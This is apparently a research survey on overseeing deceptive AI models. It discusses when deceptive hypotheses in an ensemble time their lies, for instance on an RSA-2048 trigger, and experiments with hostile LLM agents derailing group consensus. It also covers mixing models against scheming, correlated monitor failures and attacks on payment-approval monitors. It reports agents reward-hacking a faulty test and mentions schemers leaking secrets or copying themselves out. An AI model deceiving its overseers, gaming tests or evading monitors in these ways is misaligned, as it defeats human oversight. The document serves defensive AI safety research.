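An overseer who consults all ten members of an ensemble on every question automatically gets the benefit of a small α. A deceptive model could still gain by delaying its errors if the overseer later dropped some models to save money, or removed honest ones for innocent mistakes. In Demski's example of the second danger, several hypotheses predict a woman named Sally equally well, but an honest one happens to contain information about her opinions on flowers, and a deceptive one about her opinions on butter. If butter unexpectedly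 becomes important in Sally's life, the honest hypothesis loses weight and may drop out.

Cohen replied that there should also be an honest hypothesis with the same knowledge about butter, so only the relative weights of honest and deceptive hypotheses matter. That is reasonable if the program considers a vast range of them. With ten networks, there may be no honest network with the same knowledge as the most accurate deceptive one.

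A deceptive model that waits to lie can evade testing more easily than comparison with an honest model. In the 2021 discussion, Hubinger mentioned a model that behaves well until someone factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Testers who don't know the factors can't show them to the model, so they can't see how it would respond to them. An overseer who compares the model's answers with an honest model's doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, because the two will disagree when the deceptive model lies.

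### How much weight the deceivers have

The more weight the deceptive hypotheses have relative to the true one, the longer a series of staggered lies can be. A deceptive hypothesis that is 100 bits shorter than the true one has 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight.

At first, Cohen thought this might not matter, since one query removes a deceptive hypothesis however much weight it has. Christiano replied, and Cohen accepted, that there would also be about 2¹⁰⁰ such hypotheses. The short deceptive program would still be shorter than the honest one after adding any string of up to 99 bits. The extra bits could be meaningless, or they could do something useful, such as specifying when to lie.

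Christiano thought it would be surprising if the honest and deceptive programs differed in length by less than 100 bits, which is one part in ten billion for a program of a trillion bits. Cohen expected the honest program to be shorter, since it doesn't need code to determine when to lie.

Christiano has described one way the deceptive program could be shorter, which Cohen and Hutter (2025) restate and try to refute in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. An honest hypothesis has to describe the laws of physics and then specify where in the universe the data comes from. A deceptive hypothesis could instead describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings suspect that a predictor somewhere is simulating them, so they imitate data from other worlds, hoping to slip in a false prediction that gives them influence. They would imitate data only from places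 where predictions matter. If only 2²⁰⁰ of 2³⁰⁰ possible places mattered, the deceptive hypothesis would need 100 fewer bits to specify the place.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the honest hypothesis can be shortened in the same way, by specifying that the data comes from an important place. This should be shorter than describing beings who choose important places. They add that if the hypothesis with the beings were simpler, we should believe that such beings are producing our own experiences.

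This is a good reply if it takes few bits to define an important place. But Christiano's point that a short program can generate a longer one applies here too. A description of a simple universe whose inhabitants work out which places matter could define "important" in fewer bits than any direct definition, though nobody has shown which is shorter.

Christiano also observed that if Cohen's argument works, we could just use the simplest hypothesis and would not need to compare hypotheses. Cohen agreed, and said he worked on the problem in case that view was wrong. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski makes the same point and says that we know of no way to prove that deceptive hypotheses must be more complex.

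In the 2021 discussion, Vanessa Kosoy first argued that the ratio could be huge only if we were probably living in such a simulation ourselves, in which case we would have bigger problems than AI. She later told Christiano that this was a mistake, and proposed a weighting that doesn't penalize any hypothesis for specifying where its data comes from, up to a large limit on the specification's length. The deceivers would then gain no advantage from specifying this more briefly. Christiano still feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the weighting.

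### What this implies for ten trained networks

An ensemble of ten networks has far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive members. If at least one member is honest and none makes innocent mistakes, nine queries are enough, however the others time their lies. For such a group, the argument about timing therefore concerns only a few queries. The argument about weight is more important because it affects whether the group has an honest member at all.

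Suppose, as a simplification, that each training run independently produces a deceptive or an honest network in proportion to their weights.

| Deceptive weight divided by honest weight | Chance that at least one of ten is honest | Chance of an honest majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 38% |
| 9 | 65% | 0.01% |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 1 in 10²⁹ | Practically zero |

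If Cohen is right that honest programs are simpler, almost any ensemble will contain an honest model. But if the ratio is anywhere near 2¹⁰⁰, no ensemble anyone could build would contain one, and human queries would only show that every member was deceptive.

But training doesn't choose networks by description length, and separate runs aren't independent. Hubinger objected that it also doesn't produce a ranked list of hypotheses. It makes many small adjustments to one network and ends with whichever well-performing network is easiest to reach. Hubinger compared this to finding only the top hypothesis, and thought it would be very hard to get the next few as well. If the easiest network to reach is deceptive, it doesn't help that an honest one is also possible.

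Kosoy suggested several ways around this. Developers could start training from different random settings, add noise during training, or let a population of networks evolve. To test a particular prediction, they could train a second network to make the opposite prediction and compare how hard the two were to train. If the opposite prediction were almost as easy to learn, the data would not be enough to settle the question, and the system should ask a person.

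Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave very similarly, and that the differences seem to shrink as networks get larger. Vlad Mikulik added that such networks could share errors without coordinating, though he would still feel safer with an ensemble than with one model. Cohen agreed that errors might be correlated and claimed to have solved the problem only for idealized reasoning.

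Kosoy also proposed training a single network to recognise when it should ask. The network would practise in many artificial worlds, where mistakes do no harm. It would get a reward for good predictions, a penalty for bad ones and nothing for asking. Hubinger objected that a competent network would notice when it reached the real world and could start lying then. Kosoy replied that the network couldn't tell the difference if the real world resembled the artificial ones closely enough, but Hubinger doubted that anyone could arrange this for a useful system.

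Later statements by the participants haven't resolved the disagreement. In *AMA*, an April 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano said he did not expect to apply Cohen's or Kosoy's algorithms directly, partly because exact imitation isn't practical, but he hoped that work on them would teach researchers something useful. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks it is possible but unlikely that the argument about intelligent beings is correct for the advanced AI systems people will actually build.

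Hubinger first objected that Cohen's paper assumed the problem away, then became more enthusiastic about it during the discussion. But in a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that deception is the default outcome of machine learning. Cohen and Hutter still think that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Their conclusion doesn't extend to every kind of AI, and many current models also learn from rewards for completing tasks.

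## Experiments in which language-model agents try to agree

The consensus theorems give the conditions under which agreement is possible, but language models may fail to agree even when those conditions hold. Several research teams have tested this by putting models in small groups where they exchange messages, and telling some of them to disrupt the group. In these experiments, an "honest" agent is usually one that has been told to cooperate, so it may still get the answer wrong.

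### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents a task with no right answer. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to agree on one of those starting numbers. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification that all the others could read, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

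A game could end in three ways:

- **Valid consensus:** the honest agents all hold the same number, and one of them started with it.
- **Invalid consensus:** the group stops, but the honest agents hold different numbers or a number that none of them started with.
- **No consensus:** time runs out.

Consensus researchers class invalid consensus as a failure of safety, in their narrow sense of the word, and running out of time as a failure of liveness. An overseer can respond to a timeout by asking a person, but may never notice that a group has agreed on something bad.

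The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B (8 and 14 billion parameters), in groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Even with no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in valid consensus. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for groups of 16. Warning the agents that some members might be malicious lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, though none were.

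A very simple program would have succeeded every time. Without hostile agents, everyone could announce their starting number and adopt the lowest one.

Other models do much better on other tasks. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested seven models on conflicts over which agent should go to which goal, again with no hostile agents. Five of the seven agreed on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round, and Gemma 4 12B, which is smaller than Qwen3-14B, agreed on 99%. But 82% of these conflicts involved only two agents, and two agents can presumably agree much more easily than 16.

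Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones, all running Qwen3-14B. A single hostile agent made the success rate collapse. It could not have blocked the vote to stop, since a group of nine needs only six votes and eight of the agents were honest. It also had to send the same message to everyone, so it lowered the success rate only by making confusing proposals and arguing for them.

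Nearly all of these failures were timeouts, and invalid consensus remained rare. The hostile agents were told they would win if time ran out and lose if the honest agents all held the same number when the game stopped, so they had no reason to steer the group towards a particular bad number. The experiment therefore shows that stalling a group is easy, but provides little evidence about how hard it would be to mislead one.

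### Filtering out extreme values

Anand and Pappas used an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and a simpler game. Fifteen honest agents again had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, but they saw only the numbers from the previous round, without arguments. The game ran for a fixed number of rounds and counted as a success if all the honest agents held the same number at the end. Some hostile agents tried to pull the group towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

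With 15 honest agents, the condition n ≥ 3f + 1 holds for up to seven hostile ones, but the groups often failed with far fewer. The remedy was a short program that filtered what each honest agent could read. Like the trimmed mean in federated learning, it removed the f lowest and f highest numbers in each round, where f is the number of hostile agents the group must tolerate. The model received only the remaining numbers before proposing its next one.

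Suppose there are seven agents and f = 2. The honest agents send 20, 22, 23, 25 and 27, and the hostile ones send 1 and 49. The program deletes 1, 20, 27 and 49 and passes only 22, 23 and 25 to each model.

If the hostile agents both send 26 instead, the program deletes 20, 22, 26 and 27, and the models see 23, 25 and 26. One hostile number survives, but it lies within the honest range. Any hostile number that survives must lie within that range, because the program deletes two numbers at or below it and two at or above it. Only one other agent is hostile, so each of those pairs includes at least one honest number.

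The filter made a large difference. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed in ten trials of each kind. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are.

| Temperature | 2 hostile, no filter | 2 hostile, filter | 4 hostile, no filter | 4 hostile, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten trials give only rough estimates, but the gap is too large to be luck. More rounds didn't help unfiltered groups much. With six or nine hostile agents, they agreed at most 10% of the time, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

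The filter also worked when Anand and Pappas overestimated the number of hostile agents. When they set f, the assumed number, to 6, groups with zero, two or four hostile agents agreed every time. Unfiltered groups with no hostile agents agreed only 60% of the time in the same test, so part of the filter's benefit came from reducing disagreement among agents that weren't hostile. When each agent could hear from only some of the others, the filter made little difference because the unfiltered groups already did well.

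The filter kept working even with more than seven hostile agents, a number at which no method can guarantee agreement. It did so because the hostile agents kept sending extreme numbers, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer adversary could send numbers inside the honest range.

#### Which part of the system provides the guarantee

The filter controls only what the models read. The classical proofs also specify what each agent does next, but Anand and Pappas left that step to the model. Their success rate of about 100% is therefore an experimental result, not a guarantee.

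To get a guarantee, an engineer would have to write that step in code too. For example, each agent could move to the midpoint between the lowest and highest numbers left after filtering. If n ≥ 3f + 1 and messages arrive on time, the largest gap between honest agents' numbers at least halves in every round, even if the hostile agents tell different agents different things, so a gap of 50 shrinks to less than 1 within six rounds.

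The models would then supply only the starting numbers, and it wouldn't matter how well they negotiate. This seems the right way to build such systems. If several agents have to agree on a risk score, each can work out its own, and ordinary code can turn those into an agreed score, though that score may still be wrong.

### Weighting answers by confidence

Code can't sort written answers from lowest to highest, so it needs another way to decide which to discard. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, proposed using confidence. In their protocol, CP-WBFT, each agent first adopts the answer of any more confident neighbour. The system then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

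They measured confidence either by asking the model for a number between 0 and 1 or by training a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer was right. They tested groups of seven agents, six of which they labelled Byzantine, on ten maths questions and ten questions about whether a request was safe to answer. With the classifier, the groups chose the right answer every time. When the models stated their own confidence and all the agents could communicate with each other, the groups were right on 90% of the maths questions and 30% of the safety questions.

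Zheng and colleagues say this far exceeds the classical limit of one-third. But their six "Byzantine" agents were just weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, with ordinary instructions to answer the question. In one of the maths tests, 70% of the agents' first answers were right, even though six of the seven agents were supposedly Byzantine. The researchers had picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. The experiment therefore tested whether confidence can identify the better model for a task, which is useful but has little to do with deception. Ten right answers out of ten are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

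In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with an agent that gave bad answers and always claimed a confidence of 1. They put one such agent in a group with four copies of GPT-5 and two of the weaker GPT-4o, and gave the group 30 commonsense questions. When all the agents could communicate, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17%. The protocol tells agents to adopt more confident answers, so a single agent that always claims high confidence can spread its bad answers to all the others.

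In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent scores the others' answers itself. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, if they score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. With F = 3, the GPT-5 agents in the same test finished at 82%.

Another experiment tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, on problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT maths competition, with four honest agents and three hostile ones. Most of the honest agents ended up with the right answer on 10% of the problems under the confidence protocol and 93% under the new protocol.

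The new protocol's result is less impressive than it looks, because the four honest agents had solved every problem before they communicated. A trusted program that counted the seven first answers would have scored 100%, since the four matching correct answers would always have outvoted the three liars. Communication could only lower that score, but it can help when the honest agents are less capable. In another test by Lee and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of weak honest agents on maths problems from 42% to 55%, and that of stronger ones from 68% to 72%.

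The new filter also depends on how well the models score answers. Lee and colleagues prove that every answer that passes the filter scores at least as high as some reliable agent's answer. But a persuasive wrong answer can score higher than a right one. Their hostile agents only repeated a weak model's answers, so the experiments did not test deliberate persuasion.

Other protocols give more weight to agents with a good record. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* (2025) does this while keeping the usual limit of one-third faulty members. But a deceptive model can build a good record before it lies.

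#### Taking the geometric median of scores

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) divides the agents into workers, which write answers, and evaluators, which score them. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. A program takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores for each answer and selects the answer with the highest total.

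Jo and Park tested the system with eight honest evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and up to seven hostile ones. The hostile evaluators gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a correct answer when six evaluators were hostile, but chose the hostile worker's answer when seven were.

Seven of 15 evaluators is still a minority, but the median's possible error grows with the disagreement among honest evaluators, whose totals for one answer ranged from 19 to 100. The test also used only one question, and the hostile answer was easy to spot because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. The system might fail with fewer hostile evaluators if the hostile answer were more plausible.

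In a larger test on 100 multiple-choice questions, the system got 71 right. Jo and Park give a score of 50 for a protocol in which the agents take a majority vote on a leader's proposal, but they didn't run that protocol. They assumed that the leader would propose an answer of middling quality and that the majority would accept it.

### When agents read a liar's arguments

Many systems let models read and build on each other's work. In a Mixture-of-Agents system, models in one layer write responses, models in the next layer improve on them, and a final model combines the results. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested one of these systems with two layers of three agents and a final model, mostly using open models with 70 billion parameters or more.

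In the most severe case, the agents answered multiple-choice questions about a long story. Each agent saw only part of the story, and the final model saw none of it. When all the agents were truthful, the system answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. One deceptive agent in the second layer reduced this to 44.3%, not much better than the 37.9% the final model scored alone. The effect was smaller when every agent could read the whole story. In one such test, a deceptive agent reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%.

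Leaving out the deceptive agent's text raised accuracy by 45 percentage points in one comparison, even though its part of the story was lost too. A simple program could do much of this filtering automatically by sorting the three second-layer responses into two groups by similarity and discarding the smaller group. This brought accuracy in the most severe case back up to 82%. Like a vote, the method relies on an honest majority, so if two of the three agents had told the same lie, the program would probably have discarded the honest response.

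Wolf and colleagues had told the truthful agents the right answers in advance, so two of the three agents that the final model read were arguing for the right answer. A majority vote among those three would have found it. The final model went wrong because it weighed their arguments instead of taking a vote.

More recent models have the same weakness. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 in groups of five copies of the same model. Each agent saw part of a story in which people move an object around, and the group had to work out where it ended up. Two agents saw the last move, and in half of the runs one of those two lied about it.

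With everyone honest, at least three of the four other agents found the right location in 72.5% of runs. With one liar, they did so in only 14.2%. About half of the failures under deception, or roughly four runs in ten, ended with most of the four agreeing on the liar's false location, unlike the number games, which stalled. In the other failures, they reached no majority or answered "unknown".

Some of this may be unavoidable, because if the liar invents a later move that nobody else was there to see, the honest witness can't refute it, and "unknown" may be the best answer available. Settling on the location the liar claims is the more serious failure.

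False testimony misled groups even after the liar had left. In a test with GPT-5.5, the liar testified and then left before the discussion. The share of groups that found the truth was 47 percentage points lower than when the departing agent had said nothing, because honest agents kept repeating the lie. An overseer who removes a deceptive model in the middle of a discussion should therefore also delete what it wrote and restart the discussion.

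Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the moves. When they joined the discussion, the number of groups that settled on the false location fell by 90%, but fewer groups found the true one. The observers mostly turned wrong answers into abstentions, which is worthwhile if a person can then step in.

### How hostile were the hostile agents?

In most of these experiments, researchers only prompted a model to be disruptive, argue for a wrong answer or give false testimony. A group that one such agent can derail is clearly fragile, but a defence that stops such a crude attack may not stop a better one. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a hostile agent instead. They found that it reduced the rate of consensus from 46% to 14% and remained effective against existing Byzantine defences.

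Using more capable models won't necessarily make groups safer. When Wolf and colleagues made one agent deceptive in a test on open-ended questions, the system's score fell by 7 points if that agent had 8 billion parameters and by 11 points if it had 405 billion. A larger final model gave better answers, but deception lowered its score by about as much as it lowered a smaller model's.

None of the hostile agents answered correctly for a long time and then lied on one important question, as a deceptive model might. This omission matters little for rules that use only the current answers, such as a majority vote or the filter on extreme numbers, but it matters a lot for systems that rely on reputation, which these experiments barely test.

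The tasks also suited the defences, because code can easily compare numbers, multiple-choice answers and solutions to maths problems. If agents are writing software together, a defence has to rely instead on how similar the agents' outputs are or on scores from the models themselves.

The experimenters also decided in advance which agents would be hostile, whereas outside the laboratory the number of hostile agents can depend on something as minor as the wording of a prompt. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to write code just to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7% did so anyway, compared with 33% of agents in teams, even in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The researchers traced the difference to one sentence in the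 team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When they gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Every member of a team usually gets the same instructions, so a single careless sentence could lead several of them to cheat at once.

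## Measurements of whether models fail together

Every threshold so far depends on a limit on f, the number of deceptive models, and a single cause shared by the models can push f past any limit. Suppose an overseer has three models, each with a 30% chance of being deceptive. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one model is honest is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, the probability that a majority are honest is 0.784, and the probability that all three are honest is 0.7³ = 0.343. If a shared cause makes either all of the models deceptive or none of them, each of these probabilities is 0.7.

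Real groups probably lie in between. The middle column of the table assumes a 10% chance of a shared cause that makes every model deceptive, with the rest of each model's 30% risk independent.

| What the overseer needs | Independent | 10% chance of a shared cause | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one honest model | 0.973 | 0.890 | 0.7 |
| An honest majority | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.7 |
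| All three honest | 0.343 | 0.423 | 0.7 |

Correlation hurts an overseer who needs at least one honest model, but helps an overseer who needs every model to be honest. The harm in the first case grows as models are added. With ten independent models, the chance that at least one is honest is 0.999994, but with the 10% shared cause it can't exceed 0.9 however many models there are. For copies of one model, He and Yu prove a similar result. If the copies can reach the approval threshold by themselves, the chance of a bad approval is at least the chance of an event that makes them all endorse the same bad change.

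### Mixing models or copying the most trusted one

A company that can't rule out deception in any of its models can run many copies of the one it trusts most or a mixture of models. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has compared copies of one model with Google's employees. Probably fewer than 1% of the employees are spies, but the copies are likely to be either all scheming or all innocent. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* cites this comparison and argues for a mixture.

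The better choice depends on how the danger grows with the share of deceptive models. A single honest model might prevent a disaster by revealing what triggers a back door, exposing the signals that deceptive models send each other, or showing abilities that the others hide in tests. But a disaster might also take only one deceptive model, which could leak secrets, copy itself to outside servers or sabotage research.

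The post illustrates this with ten models. It assumes a 20% chance that all of them scheme and a 20% chance that none do. In the remaining 60% of cases, each model becomes deceptive independently, with a probability of 10% for the most trusted model and 20% for each of the others. The table uses these figures to compare running only the most trusted model with running all ten in equal shares.

| How the danger grows | Risk with the most trusted model only | Risk with an equal mix |
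|---|---|---|
| Slowly at first (if half the models scheme, the risk is 3%) | 26% | 20% |
| In proportion to the share that scheme | 26% | 31% |
| One schemer is enough for a catastrophe | 26% | 73% |

Mixing helps only if a catastrophe takes many schemers, and even then it can't remove the 20% chance that every model schemes.

The post's author thinks it more likely that one honest model is enough for safety than that one schemer is enough for catastrophe. A commenter was less sure. If an all-schemer group has a 30% chance of smuggling out a model, then a 50% chance each of an all-honest group and an all-schemer group carries a 15% risk. A group that is half honest and half schemers is safer only if its risk is below 15%. The commenter thought an honest monitor would help more than halving the schemers' opportunities, but didn't know whether it would help enough.

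The commenter also suggested avoiding much of this dilemma by letting one model act and having different models check its work. A deceptive checker can overlook an attack or raise false alarms, but it has far fewer ways to do harm than a model that can act. The case for mixing is therefore stronger for models that only answer an overseer's questions than for agents that can each reach the company's servers.

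### Listing the sets that may fail together

A single number f describes the danger poorly when a group includes models from different companies. Suppose three of an overseer's five models come from company A, one from B and one from C. A flaw in A's training could make all three of its models fail together, so f would have to be 3, and no vote among five models tolerates that. But f = 3 also allows for many combinations of failures that may be very unlikely, such as B's and C's models failing along with one of A's.

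A fail-prone system replaces the number with a list of the sets of models that may fail together. Here the list has three entries: A's three models, B's model, and C's model. Computer scientists have used such lists since the 1990s. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies them to AI models that approve or reject another agent's actions.

With this list, the overseer can act whenever models from at least two companies approve. If only one listed set fails at a time, at least one of the approving models is honest. If all of A's models fail, the models from B and C can still approve good actions. Under a majority vote, a mistake shared by A's three models would decide the outcome.

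The thresholds that apply when any f of n models may fail have direct counterparts for lists:

| Kind of question | Condition on the list | If any f may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-verifying: a right answer comes with evidence that anyone can check | No one listed set contains every model | n > f |
| Factual: every honest model gives the same answer | No two listed sets together contain every model | n > 2f |
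| A judgement on which honest models may differ, or a case where someone equivocates | No three listed sets together contain every model | n > 3f |

The reasons are the same as for a single number. One honest model can supply the evidence for a self-verifying question. For a factual question, if two listed sets together contained every model, there would again be two worlds that no overseer could tell apart. For judgements, any two groups that could each approve a decision must share an honest member, and they might not if all the models they shared belonged to a third listed set. A single trusted overseer avoids this last problem.

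The group of five meets the condition for factual questions because any two of its listed sets together leave out at least one company, but it fails the condition for judgements because the three sets together contain all five models.

#### A grid of model families and sources

Models can share a source of information as well as a developer. Zanolini considers nine monitors, one for each combination of three model families and three sources. Suppose an attack can make one whole family fail and also corrupt one source, so that everything in one row and one column of the grid fails:

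| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Family B | Fails | Works | Works |
| Family C | Fails | Works | Works |

That is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 monitors, which outvote the other four.

Giving the monitors unequal votes doesn't help. There are nine possible attacks, one for each choice of a row and a column, and each monitor fails in five of them. An attack therefore captures five-ninths of the votes on average, however the overseer distributes them. At least one attack captures that share or more, leaving the working monitors with a minority.

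Yet a safe rule exists, because two attacks can cover at most two rows and two columns, which always leaves out at least one monitor. The overseer can approve an action unless some row and column together contain all the monitors that approved it. The five failed monitors can't get an action approved on their own under this rule, but the four working ones can, because any single row and column together miss at least one of them.

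On a grid of four families and four sources, an attack captures only 7 of 16 monitors, so an ordinary majority vote is enough.

### Validators that follow the protocol and make the same mistake

The sets on the list can include models that aren't deceptive. He and Yu, for example, allow for e validators that follow the protocol but endorse the same wrong change, and u validators that follow it but fail to support a good change. Requiring q approvals keeps bad changes out if q > f + e, and lets good ones through if q ≤ n − f − u.

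In a hypothetical example, one of seven validators is faulty. If all seven are copies of one model, e might be 5 and u might be 2. Blocking bad changes then requires a threshold of seven approvals, but a good change is guaranteed only four, so no threshold works. If the validators come from three model families, e might be 2 and u might be 1, and a threshold of five works. Treating every validator that endorses the mistake as fully Byzantine would require ten validators. Seven are enough because mistaken validators that never equivocate can't help two conflicting decisions pass.

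Overseers then need to measure e, which is harder than measuring how often pairs of models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as independence would predict. All three might be wrong on the same quarter, with exactly one wrong on every other question. Or each pair might be wrong together on a separate quarter, with no model wrong on the remaining quarter. The pairwise figures are the same in both cases, even though the models can give a unanimous wrong answer only in the first.

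Rare joint failures also take a lot of testing to measure. To show with 95% confidence that models fail together on fewer than one in a million questions, an evaluator needs about three million questions with no joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for software with extremely strict reliability requirements, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

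### Independently written programs

Engineers tried to make programs fail independently long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program and the system votes on their results. The cost of writing several versions was a major obstacle, but language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions again.

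The classic test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

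Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such tests would be expected if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two students missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs written at different universities also failed together. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

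Voting would still have reduced failures by a factor of about 19. Their results imply that, averaged over every possible group of three programs, at least two of the three would have failed together on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 1 in a million, a reduction by a factor of several hundred.

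Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one application, with programs of at most about a thousand lines. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately.

### Mistakes that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same answer on questions that both got wrong. They used the results of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models on about 12,000 questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard.

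| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Whether models make the same mistakes matters to an overseer who counts matching answers. If two of three models give the same wrong answer, they outvote the third, and the overseer sees no sign of a problem. If their wrong answers differ, no two answers match, so the overseer knows to ask a person.

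Using models from different companies helped less than one might hope. When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

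More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Part of the reason may be that the few questions very accurate models still get wrong are more likely to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the key. When models agree on those questions, they aren't really sharing a mistake. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fit job descriptions and compared the ratings with people's.

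Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of agreement that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. It subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, then divides the result by the largest value it could have had. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90%, their score is (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or nearly 0.5. A score of zero means that they agree no more than independent models would.

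By this measure too, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled themselves, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

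A model is therefore least useful for checking another when the two are most alike, because it tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. This also weakens a recommendation in *The Case for Mixed Deployment* to save money by training many variants of one base model instead of training several models from scratch, since the variants will probably share more mistakes than unrelated models do.

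### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini measured which monitors fail together under attack. An AI agent proposed to pay a supplier, and twelve monitors each decided whether to approve the payment. Each monitor was one of four small open models and saw only one of three sources: the supplier's invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's web portal. The attacks tried either to get a fraudulent payment approved or to get a correct one blocked.

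In a pilot study, Zanolini put every set of monitors that failed together on a single list. Two of these sets together contained all twelve monitors, which would mean that no rule could both be safe and let correct payments through. But both sets had failed by blocking correct payments, and neither had approved a fraud.

Zanolini therefore made two lists, one of sets of monitors that might wrongly approve an action and one of sets that might wrongly reject one. A good rule is possible if no set from the first list and set from the second together contain every monitor. If at most a monitors would approve a bad action and at most r would reject a good one, then a + r + 1 monitors are enough. With five monitors, an overseer who acts on two approvals can cope with one monitor that wrongly approves and three that wrongly reject. A deceptive model may be able to err in both directions, in which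 case it belongs in sets on both lists.

Zanolini then ran a larger study, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks in advance. Every attack that reliably got frauds approved worked only among monitors that read the same source. This suggests approving a payment only if the monitors that approve it have, between them, read at least two different sources.

Zanolini compared this rule with several ways of counting votes. The test included many correct payments that an attacker was trying to block, so the figures are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

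| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Best vote count (votes weighted by past accuracy) | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number of approvals | 33.2% |
| Simple majority | 57.1% |

The two-source rule and the weighted vote were equally safe, each letting through about one fraud in a thousand.

The preregistered worst-case test failed. No rule for the twelve monitors withstands every attack in the study. One attack made ten of them reject correct payments. The other two read the same source, so corrupting it could lead both to approve a fraud. An overseer who acts on those two approvals alone could let that fraud through, but requiring more approvals would block correct payments during the first attack. Zanolini had committed in advance to reporting such a result as negative, and did so.

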